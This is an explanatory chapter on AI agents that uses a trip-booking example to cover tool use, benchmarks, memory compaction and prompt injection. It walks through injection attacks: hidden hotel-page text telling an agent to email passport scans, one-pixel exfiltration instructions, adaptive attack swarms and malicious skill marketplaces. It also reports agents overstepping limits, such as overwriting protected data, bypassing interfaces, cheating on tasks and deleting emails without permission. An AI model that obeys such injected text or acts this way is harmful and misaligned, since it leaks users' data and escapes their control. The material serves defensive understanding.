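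Checks at fixed points can limit the damage from mistakes while still letting the agent carry out a long task. The best times for them are just before many later steps depend on a choice, and just before a step that can't be undone. On the Lisbon trip, the user could confirm the names and dates before the agent starts comparing fares, and the complete itinerary before it buys the first ticket. A wrong date would then waste a few minutes of searching rather than the money for six non-refundable flights.

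## Using tools to act on other software

An agent that buys flights uses other companies' software. It does so through tools, which are anything the harness can run for the model, from a calculator to a desktop computer.

### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose the Lisbon agent needs flights for the two colleagues in Berlin. The harness has already put a description of each tool into the context. The flight search's description lists its parameters: two airport codes, a date, the number of passengers and a maximum price. The model may know nothing else about the tool, so gaps in the description cause mistakes. If the description doesn't mention that fares exclude baggage, the agent may pick a flight that looks cheap but costs more than the others once bags are included.

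The model then decides whether it needs a tool. It could skip the search and quote a typical fare from its training data, which may be years out of date. If it does search, it has to choose the right tool. The company's expense system can also search for flights to Lisbon, but it returns flights the team took last year.

Next, the model fills in the arguments, which are the values for the parameters, and writes the call:

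```json
{
  "tool": "search_flights",
  "arguments": {
    "from": "BER",
    "to": "LIS",
    "date": "2026-10-13",
    "passengers": 2,
    "max_price_eur": 200
  }
}
```

The price limit is easy to get wrong. The agent may enter €200 as the limit per person, while the tool applies it to the total for both tickets, so the search returns no results.

Before running the call, the harness checks that the required arguments are there and in the right format. It would reject "13 October" as a date, and the model could read the error message and try again. But it would accept 2026-11-13, which is a valid date in the wrong month.

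The harness then executes the call by sending it to the search company's server. The server might time out, or return fares it stored yesterday that have since sold out. Finally, the harness adds the result to the context:

```json
{
  "departs": "2026-10-13T21:40",
  "arrives": "2026-10-14T00:30",
  "total_price_eur": 178
}
```

The flight leaves on the right day and costs less than the limit, but it lands half an hour after midnight. If the agent checks only the departure date, two people will reach their hotel early in the morning, just hours before a nine o'clock meeting. Most of the mistakes in this example produce no error message, so the agent has to spot them in results that look normal.

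### How models learn to use tools

Toolformer, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, was an early demonstration that a model could largely teach itself when to call a tool. The model inserted possible calls into ordinary text, such as a calculation in a sentence about percentages, and a program ran them. The researchers then measured how badly the model predicted the words that followed, a quantity called the loss. They kept a call only if

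min(*L*₀, *L*₁) − *L*₂ ≥ *τ*,

where *L*₀ is the loss without the call, *L*₁ is the loss with the call but not its result, *L*₂ is the loss with both, and *τ* is a threshold. In other words, the result had to make the next words noticeably easier to predict. Training on the calls that passed taught the model to make similar ones.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that this kind of tool use is typically limited to single calls. Booking a trip, however, takes a long series of calls in which each result affects the next choice. Developers therefore also train models on examples of complete runs, written by people or by stronger models. These examples teach the format and the usual order of calls, but a model that sees only error-free runs learns little about recovering from its own mistakes.

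Reinforcement learning lets an agent practice in a simulated environment, such as a working copy of an airline's booking system with invented customers. After each attempt, a program compares the database with the correct final version and resets it, so the agent can waste thousands of non-refundable tickets without costing anyone money. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes working with a company that makes contract software to turn contracting workflows into training tasks. However, the simulation has to include the awkward parts of the real system. If payments never time out in training, the model gets no practice in handling timeouts.

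### Finding one tool among hundreds

An agent with 200 tools, each with a 500-token description, would fill 100,000 tokens of context before reading the user's request. That is a tenth of a million-token window, and most of the descriptions would be irrelevant to any one job.

The harness can instead give the model a short entry for each tool, perhaps 20 tokens long, and load the full description only when the model requests it. For 200 tools, the entries take 4,000 tokens, and three full descriptions add 1,500. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came with this kind of tool search in March 2026, which reduced token use by 47%, according to Future Humanism (2026).

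An agent may never find the tool it needs. If it searches for "refund" and the tool's name is "reverse_transaction", it may conclude that refunds are impossible. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced τ-Banking, a test in which an agent serves a bank's customers and must search roughly 700 linked documents for both the bank's rules and the available tools. Leading models succeeded on about 25% of tasks on a single try, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). Even with the necessary documents already in the context, the best models reached only about 40%, which suggests that search problems caused less than half of the failures. These results are from the first half of 2026, so newer models may do better.

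### Writing code that calls many tools

In the basic loop, every tool result goes through the model. If the Lisbon agent compares five dates in both directions for three cities, it makes 30 searches. At 2,000 tokens per search, the results add 60,000 tokens to the context, mostly about flights the user won't take.

The agent can instead write a short program that calls the tools and returns only what it needs:

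```python
for city in ["BER", "MAD", "WAW"]:
    flights = search_flights(city, "LIS", "2026-10-13", passengers=2)
    in_time = [f for f in flights if f.arrives < "2026-10-13T22:00"]
    print(city, sorted(in_time, key=lambda f: f.total_price)[:3])
```

The harness runs the program in a sandbox, and at most nine flights enter the context. Code is also better than a language model at sorting and adding up long lists. But the program can make many calls before the model sees any result. A wrong date in this loop wastes only three searches, but if the loop bought tickets, it would waste the fares, so purchases are safer as separate calls.

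A simpler way to save time is to let the model request several actions at once. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested this on long computer tasks. With batching, Claude Opus 4.8 needed 103 turns per task instead of 190.5, and it fully completed 20.6% of tasks instead of 18.5%. That difference is about two tasks out of 108, so the clear benefit was fewer turns.

Working through code can also bypass rules that an application would enforce. In the same tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its actions on code, files and direct connections to programs. It earned about as much partial credit as Claude Opus 4.7 while using a quarter as many output tokens. But in a purchasing task, it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

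### Operating a screen

Some software has no interface for other programs. A small hotel may take bookings only through its website, so the agent has to use the site as a person would. The harness takes a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at particular coordinates, and the harness performs it and takes another screenshot. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists the available actions as mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and moving or resizing windows. Some harnesses also give the model a structured list of the items on the screen.

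The model first has to find the right button. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this on screenshots of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that finds the button can still miss it if the button moves. In one travel-booking task in OSWorld 2.0, an advertisement that a person would close without thinking drifts across the page. The agent sees the close button and decides to click it, but clicks where it used to be.

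Partly for this reason, the tasks that are easy for agents aren't always the ones that are easy for people. Only 11.1% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour were also easy for the agents.

### Skills

Even with every tool it needs, an agent may not know how a particular company books travel. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code, that supplies this knowledge. Jiang and colleagues define it as

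*S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*),

where *C* is the condition for using the skill, *π* is the procedure, *T* is the condition for stopping, and *R* is the interface, meaning the skill's name, inputs and outputs. A tool performs one operation, while a skill can combine several tools with rules about when to use each.

A skill is usually a main document of instructions with supporting files (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*). A team-travel skill might contain the company's fare rules, a script that adds the cost of bags and hotel nights to each fare, and an instruction to buy nothing until there is a suitable flight for everyone. For a team of six, the procedure stops when the airline's system shows six tickets.

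Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average. Skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered success rates by 1.3 points, because they contained wrong or overly specific advice. For example, an agent that books one trip on a Tuesday may record "book on Tuesdays" as a rule.

Anyone can publish a skill, and one platform, SkillsMP, lists more than 700,000. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace and used them to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

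### Testing calls and conversations

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gives a model a request and some tool descriptions, and a program checks whether the model chose the right function and filled in acceptable values. In some cases none of the tools fits, so the model should make no call. Later versions add multi-turn conversations. A good score on single calls is evidence that a model can write the flight search above, but not that it would notice the arrival time.

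τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") tests whole conversations. The agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop, follows a written policy, and talks to a customer played by another language model. In the airline part, it has 13 tools, six of which change the database, according to *CAST* (2026). *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an agent succeeds only if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome and its messages contain all the required information. A successor, τ²-bench, adds phone support, in which the customer has tools too and the agent has to explain how to use them.

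Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated the benchmark into Japanese and repaired it along the way. These are some of their results, averaged over three attempts per task:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (a small model) | 24.0% | 6.7% | 33.6% |

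The study tested only models, so it doesn't show how many of these tasks trained staff would get right. The repairs to the tasks matter at least as much as the scores, because about 10% of the original airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so an agent could pass only by guessing the expected one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% on six of the original airline tasks in English and 77.8% on the repaired versions.

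The original scoring also left out attempts that kept ending in empty or malformed responses. This gave Qwen3.5-4B 93.3% on the airline tasks, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 85.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures, Qwen3.5-4B's score fell to 28.7%.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes. GLM-5.2 failed 63 of its attempts at the Japanese shop tasks, and a language model acting as judge attributed 36 of those failures to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. If the judge was roughly right, the strongest agents are better at these tasks than their scores indicate. But a database check can also pass an attempt that should fail. *CXBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes a return correctly but breaks the policy by not first getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

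### Succeeding every time

A company that books many trips needs consistent results, which τ-bench measures with pass^*k*, the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. If a tester runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, the estimate is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks. With three successes in four attempts, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 3/6 = 50%, and pass^4 is zero.

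An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt has a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, which is its pass^8. But an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, and its pass^8 is 90%. Real agents fall somewhere in between because repeated attempts at the same task often have the same result, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

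A company would need to handle these two agents differently. It could give a person the task that one agent always fails, but it would have to check every booking made by the agent that fails at random.

### Testing computer use

OSWorld tests agents on a real desktop in a virtual machine, with tasks like editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. Epoch AI explains that a program checks only the final state of the machine, so an agent can complete a task in an unintended way without losing points. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the agent is supposed to report that they can't be done.

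In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of tasks on the improved version, OSWorld-Verified, and the top system completed 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The usual human baseline of 72.4% is only a rough comparison, because it comes from the original 2024 tasks and the designers have since revised the instructions. The tasks are short, typically taking a person about two minutes.

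OSWorld 2.0 therefore has 108 much longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence spread across emails, bank records and an old report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible, but there is no human success rate to compare with the agents' scores. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints that earn partial credit, and the test also counts how many tasks an agent finishes completely.

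Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the newest result below. Steel.dev lists the Fable 5.1 result on its leaderboard and notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading.

| Model | Version of the test | Partial score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0, modified | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, tasks that work offline | 89.3% | not given |

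The versions differ, so the table can't show exactly how much the models improved, but progress has clearly been fast. On the OSWorld 2.1 offline tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% and its successor scored six points higher. The difference between partial and full completion matters more to a user. An expense claim that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints earns 96%, but the one it fails could be the account number.

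Agents are also far from perfect at other office work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reports scores of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

### Why tools are hard to use

Many failures are silent. An empty list of flights can mean that the route is full, the airport code is wrong, or the search failed. In OSWorld 2.0's expense task, agents submitted claims with wrong or missing details and treated the submission as proof of success. Across the models examined, recovering from and repairing mistakes made up less than 7% of the agents' activity.

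Interfaces also change, sometimes without anyone updating the descriptions. Yano and colleagues give an accidental example, in which an automatic translation of τ-bench put the tool descriptions into Japanese while the tools still expected English arguments. On the shop tasks in this version, GLM-5.2 had 54 failures caused by the test itself, mainly because of the mismatch, compared with 4 in a carefully adapted version. A travel site could cause the same problem by renaming a fare class without updating the tool description.

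Some actions can't be undone. One agent in the OSWorld 2.0 tests published a software project with a secret access key still in one of its files. Deleting the file afterwards wouldn't help if someone had already copied the key.

Retrying a request can repeat an action that has already succeeded. If a payment request times out, the timeout doesn't show whether the payment failed or only the reply was lost. Retrying is sensible for a search, but retrying a payment may buy a second ticket. Suppose 1% of payments go through without a reply and the agent always retries. Over six tickets, the chance of at least one double charge is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. Payment services can prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique code that the harness attaches to the purchase and reuses on every retry, so that the service recognises the repeat and charges the card only once. Without such a key, the agent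 should check for an existing reservation before it retries.

### The effect on risk

If a chatbot gives the wrong date, the error does no harm until a person acts on it. An agent with a payment tool can itself buy a ticket for the wrong date. It may also take shortcuts that the user never sees. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 OSWorld 2.0 runs and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Many of these shortcuts may be harmless, but one agent repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored the program's warnings about recovering documents.

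Newer models appear to be more careful. OpenAI tested several models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, and reports bad outcomes in 2.4% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the test and sells GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison with its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is probably more reliable than the comparison with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

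Tools also let an agent catch its own mistakes. It can look up a fare instead of recalling one, run the code it wrote, or open a file to confirm that a change was made. These checks mostly use tools that read information without changing anything, like seven of the 13 tools in τ-bench's airline, so a harness can usually allow them without asking the user. After buying the Berlin tickets, the Lisbon agent could retrieve the reservation from the airline and compare the names and arrival time with the original request. If it found only then that the flight lands at half past midnight, it might still be able to cancel, but checking before payment would have avoided the need to.

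## Prompt injection and permissions

Even a read-only tool can expose an agent to attack, because everything the agent reads goes into its context, and some of it may come from people who want the agent to do something other than its task. The Lisbon agent might open 200 web pages while comparing hotels, and anyone can write a web page.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. When a website looks up a customer in a database, it can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs what the customer typed as a command. A language model has no such separation. The harness labels each piece of text with its source, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only a learned tendency to follow them. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets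 glued together into a sequence of tokens". Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on websites that mix commands with data.

Suppose the Lisbon agent opens the page of a small hotel near the meeting. The page has a paragraph below the room rates, in type too small for a person to notice. It is written as a new check-in policy for AI agents, with instructions to email the guests' passport scans to an outside address. The harness adds the whole page to the context and calls the model again. The model may carry on comparing rates, or it may write a tool call that emails the scans. In the second case, the harness receives a correctly formatted call from an agent that has permission to send email. The agent may then book the right rooms, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

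Unlike overreach, prompt injection needs an attacker. It differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. Hostile text can also reach an agent through routes such as a tool's description, the agent's own saved notes and messages from other agents.

Pages like this are already online. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from about 1.09 million different pages that a working browser agent had read over a year and that simple checks had flagged as suspicious. Three language models judged that 58,036 of these suspicious pages (5.3%) contained a real attempt to redirect an agent. Fake policy updates and fake verification requests were common. In about a quarter of the final collection, the injected text and the page had no language in common, and the injected text was most often in English.

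### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The Lisbon agent has all three, because it can read the passport scans in the team's mail, it reads the hotel page and it can send email.

Removing any one of these three capabilities stops the attack. If the agent can't open the mailbox, it may follow the instructions on the hotel page but has no scans to send. If it works only from the company's own list of approved hotels, the attacker's text never reaches it. If it can't send anything outside the company, it may collect the scans, but they stay inside the company.

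It is hard to block every route by which an agent could leak data. Willison points out that any web request can carry stolen data, even one that only loads an image, and so can a link the user clicks. Email meets all three conditions by itself, because a mailbox holds private data, accepts messages from anyone and can send them. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's code editor. A web page that looked like a technical guide hid instructions for the agent in one-pixel type. The agent collected passwords and code from the user's files, then used a browser to send them to a malicious site.

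The three conditions apply only to data theft. The hotel page could also cause the agent to book a worse room or cancel a flight, and neither requires access to private data.

### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the user's request overrides anything in a tool result. The model practises on cases where the two conflict and scores well if it follows the user. This adds no steps when the agent runs. It makes the model less likely to obey instructions in a web page, but the model may still do so. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites an attacking model that learned by trial and error to get past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, although both had built-in instruction rankings.

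A filter is a separate model that checks each page before the agent reads it. It requires an extra model call per page, and it can miss attacks or flag harmless pages. In Chen and colleagues' tests on HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra missed about 3.5% of attacks and flagged 14% of harmless pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed about a fifth of attacks and flagged only 4% of harmless pages. The miss rates follow from the reported accuracy, because half of the pages contained an attack. With GPT-6 Astra as its filter, the Lisbon agent would lose almost 30 of 200 harmless pages.

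Chen and colleagues trained a much smaller model for this purpose, and it did better, flagging 1.4% of harmless pages and missing about 2% of attacks. However, its training and test pages came from the same collection, so it may do worse on new kinds of attack.

A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Some models in the study flagged an injection when their only job was to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. Su and Cardie found a similar gap with ambiguous questions.

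### How often attacks succeed

An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. With 500 attempts, it is over 99%. This supports Willison's view that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security.

Real prompt injection attempts aren't independent. A model that ignores an injected text once will probably ignore the same text again, which helps the defender. But an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it against everyone who runs the same model.

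Attack success rates mean little unless the attackers adapted to the defence. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. When researchers then let attacks adapt to twelve published defences, success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90%. By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for fewer than 1% of human-written attacks reused from a public competition. Because the attacks were reused, this result doesn't show how the models would do against someone who adapts to them.

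Chen and colleagues measured how adapting prompt injections affects their success against seven models. The original injections, taken from real pages, succeeded in 0.5–4% of cases. A program then rewrote each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79–95% for the other five.

Repeated attempts might explain much of that rise, since at least one of 64 independent attempts at the original success rates would succeed 27–93% of the time. Users are still at risk, because an attacker can make the failed attempts on a private copy of the agent, and the victim may only face the attack that works.

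Kurakin and colleagues used a stronger attacker, a swarm of agents that share notes and compare their best attempts. In one of the 100 scenarios, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the injected text tries to make the agent record someone's medical readings. The researchers chose harmless goals like this so that a model couldn't pass by recognising a dangerous action. The swarm reliably tricked models that had looked robust in public tests, and it did better when a more capable model ran it. The researchers had switched off the protections around Gemini, so the result applies to the models and not to Google's products.

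### Why an agent can't ignore everything it reads

An agent can't do its job well if it ignores every instruction it comes across, even though doing so would protect it from all these attacks. The hotel page may say that groups of six must request rooms by email, and the agent has to do so to get the rooms. Even a request for passport details could be genuine, because many hotels register their guests.

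In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built the Task Alignment Benchmark to test whether agents can distinguish instructions they need for a task from unrelated ones. They took 89 technical jobs from Terminal-Bench, removed something essential from each request and put it where the agent would find it, such as in a file. They put a harmless, unrelated instruction next to it. In one task, the user wants to recover records from a damaged database. The text the agent finds explains the damage, but also includes an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

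The score multiplies two rates:

*T* = *U* × *R*.

*U* is how often the agent completes the job after seeing the useful text, counting only jobs it can do with the full request. *R* is how often it leaves the irrelevant instruction alone after seeing it. These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Model | Original jobs completed | *U* | *R* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
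| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 made the best use of the text it needed, but it also carried out the irrelevant instruction almost three-quarters of the time. These instructions were harmless, so a model that follows one to save a version number might still refuse one to email a passport scan.

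Agents ignored irrelevant instructions less often when the instructions resembled their task. MiniMax-M2.7 ignored 88% of generic instructions but only 50% of those written to fit the task. An attacker who expects AI travel agents to visit a hotel page can exploit this, for example by planting a fake check-in policy there.

Mavali and colleagues also tried six defences against prompt injection, and most of them suppressed the useful text along with the irrelevant instruction. One, SIC, uses a model to clean up tool results before the agent reads them. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut the rate of following irrelevant instructions from 65% to 3%, but it also cut the share of jobs completed from 36% to 1%. Task Shield cut the rate of following irrelevant instructions to 7%, and the same model still completed 33% of jobs, but the defence didn't work nearly as well with the other two models tested.

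### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

If neither the model nor a filter can reliably pick out hostile instructions, the rest of the system has to limit the damage when they miss one. One way is to separate the part that reads untrusted text from the part that decides what to do. Mavali and colleagues describe one such design, CaMeL, in which a planner sees only the user's request and an executor handles tool results. CaMeL also restricts how data flows between the two.

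In the Lisbon example, the planner might plan to fetch hotel pages, extract the prices and cancellation terms, and book the cheapest suitable rooms. The hostile paragraph could make the executor return a false price, but it couldn't add a step that emails passport scans. The same restriction also blocks useful instructions. If the hotel takes group bookings only by email, the planner can't add that step because it never sees the page. Users also have to declare in advance what they will allow, which Mavali and colleagues consider infeasible for long jobs whose steps only become clear along the way.

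Least privilege is easier to combine with an ordinary agent. While the Lisbon agent compares hotels, it needs the web but not the mailbox. When it books, it needs names and a card but not unfamiliar web pages. Its access should change between these stages, and the booking stage should start with a fresh context that contains only the chosen hotel, the dates and the price. Otherwise, the hostile paragraph would still be in the context when the mailbox became available. A travel-only card with a €3,000 limit would cap the loss if something still went wrong.

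The main drawback of least privilege is the extra work for whoever sets up the agent. They have to decide what access each stage needs, and an agent with too little will stop halfway through a job. People are therefore tempted to grant broad access once and never review it.

The harness can also ask the user to approve consequential actions. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) recommends human confirmation or other safeguards for irreversible steps like payments. Confirmation takes the user's time and attention, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command anyway. The wording of the question probably matters too. A user is more likely to refuse "Send six passport scans to an address outside the company?" than "Complete hotel check-in?" The harness should write the question from the tool call, because the injected text may have influenced the agent's own description.

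### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises the company's account (the title gives the amount in Singapore dollars). In June, an employee downloaded a program the hackers had tampered with. In September, a job-hunting engineer downloaded malicious code after a fake interview. On 20 October, the attacker used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The theft took place nine days later.

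The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) adds that the attackers used the AI tool to get a deployment token, a credential for launching software on Binance's systems. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

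These reports don't explain how the attacker misused the AI tool, and none mentions prompt injection. Someone who controls an employee's computer may be able to give the tool instructions directly, without hiding them in a web page. The theft is therefore poor evidence about how well models resist injection.

The Binance hack is better evidence about permissions. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that only the attacker's use of the victim's AI was new. He says the rest was conventional, including reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and that "none of it required a model". If he is right, a narrower permission might have stopped the theft even though the attacker had access to the AI tool.

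### Whether more capable models resist better

Newer models often resist better than older ones from the same company. *Divide and Inject* (2026), which tests injections that arrive in fragments, reports these average success rates for attacks on three OpenAI models:

| Model | Email | GitHub (code hosting) | Slack (workplace chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 41% | 89% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 44% | 37% |
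| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 7% | 0% |

The trend isn't consistent across tests. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4, but in only 8.4% with GPT-5 Nano, a small model. Attacks on small models may sometimes fail because the models can't carry out the attacker's instructions properly. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) urges caution about its own comparisons, partly because the automated attacker it used had been trained against Claude models.

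General ability doesn't seem to protect a model from prompt injection. In Mavali and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed about the same share of the original jobs, but GPT-5.5's resistance to irrelevant instructions was 27% and Claude Opus 4.7's was 94%. Kurakin and colleagues found that open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had very little resistance despite strong results on ordinary benchmarks. Training aimed at injection probably explains more of the difference, though neither study isolated its effect. Attackers also benefit from better models, so a model that resists current attacks may not resist those developed next year.

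## Keeping and using long-term memory

Starting a fresh context before booking keeps a hostile hotel page away from the payment step, but it also removes everything else the agent has read. Suppose Ana, one of the six people going to Lisbon, mentioned in an email that she is vegetarian. For the agent to remember this when it books the team dinner, the harness has to store it outside the context window, in long-term memory.

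Some memories only need to last for one run. For example, the agent might keep a file of the tickets it has bought, so that it doesn't buy any twice after its context fills up. Other memories are useful across runs, like Ana's diet, which will still matter at next year's meeting.

A memory can record an event, a fact or a procedure. "Ana ordered steak for a client" is an event, "Ana is vegetarian" is a fact, and "add the cost of bags before comparing fares" is a procedure. Agents can work out procedures from records of past runs and save them as skills, as Zhou and colleagues describe. Confusing these kinds of memory can lead to errors, such as ordering meat for Ana because the agent took the steak order as a fact about her diet.

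### Why a larger context window isn't enough

The harness could instead put the whole history into the context, but that gets expensive because each new token takes more computation as the context grows. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured this for three open models on rented processors. Generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Users often don't notice, because providers tend to quote one price per token whatever the length.

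Models also use long inputs less well, though length itself may not be the main cause. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports tests on inputs of 512 to 32,000 tokens, filled with either neutral text or statements resembling the answer. Loss, which rises as the model assigns the right answer a lower probability, was multiplied by 9 to 110 when a single statement gave a different value for the same item. Across 126,473 trials on five models, attention to the right passage explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2–8%. For the Lisbon agent, three emails with different meeting dates may therefore be a bigger problem than 50 pages of fare rules. But the tested inputs were short by current standards, so length could matter more at a million tokens.

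The kind of task matters too. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall stayed fairly stable as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but models got steadily worse at tracking something that changes. So an agent might find Ana's email in a long history but lose track of which tickets it has exchanged. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four flagship models gave up or gave wrong answers long before their context windows were full, even on searches that seemed within their ability.

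### What gets lost in a summary

Compaction replaces a long history with a summary. In the version that *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the harness also keeps the last few steps word for word. According to *Slipstream* (2026), many harnesses compact well before the context window is full, to avoid the problems of long inputs.

Agents often complete their tasks about as well after compaction. Belcak and colleagues kept contexts short, at roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

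But they also argue that benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is. In a benchmark, the goal doesn't change and the agent's progress is saved in files, so the agent can reread most of what a summary leaves out. A user's instructions may exist only in the context, and then the agent can't reread them if the summary leaves them out.

One of their benchmarks has an agent rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the agents had instructions to include constraints. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule missing from one stays missing from later ones. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Some agents cheated on these tasks, but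 they began doing so before the first summary, so the missing rules don't explain the cheating.

Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given. They dropped 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A summary of the Lisbon job would probably keep "six people, arriving on the 13th" but might well drop "don't touch Marek's existing booking".

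An agent can act without permission when compaction drops an instruction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model well behind the current leaders, so newer agents may be more careful.

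In wider tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average, compared with the 81% in real sessions. They mostly used small open models for these tests and placed a single instruction in about 100,000 tokens of largely unrelated text, so the 81% is probably closer to what users of the leading coding agents experience.

Summaries can also make a plan look like a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction an agent can't tell a plan it wrote from something it learned from outside. "Hotel: six rooms, 13th to 15th" might mean that the agent has booked the rooms or only that it intended to. The paper proposes checking each entry against the full history before discarding that history, and deleting any entry the history doesn't support.

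An agent can also keep notes in files, which survive compaction unchanged. This works well for a list of tickets but less well as a backup for what compaction drops, because an agent has no reason to look up a rule it doesn't know it has lost. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, no model did better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

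### The memory cycle

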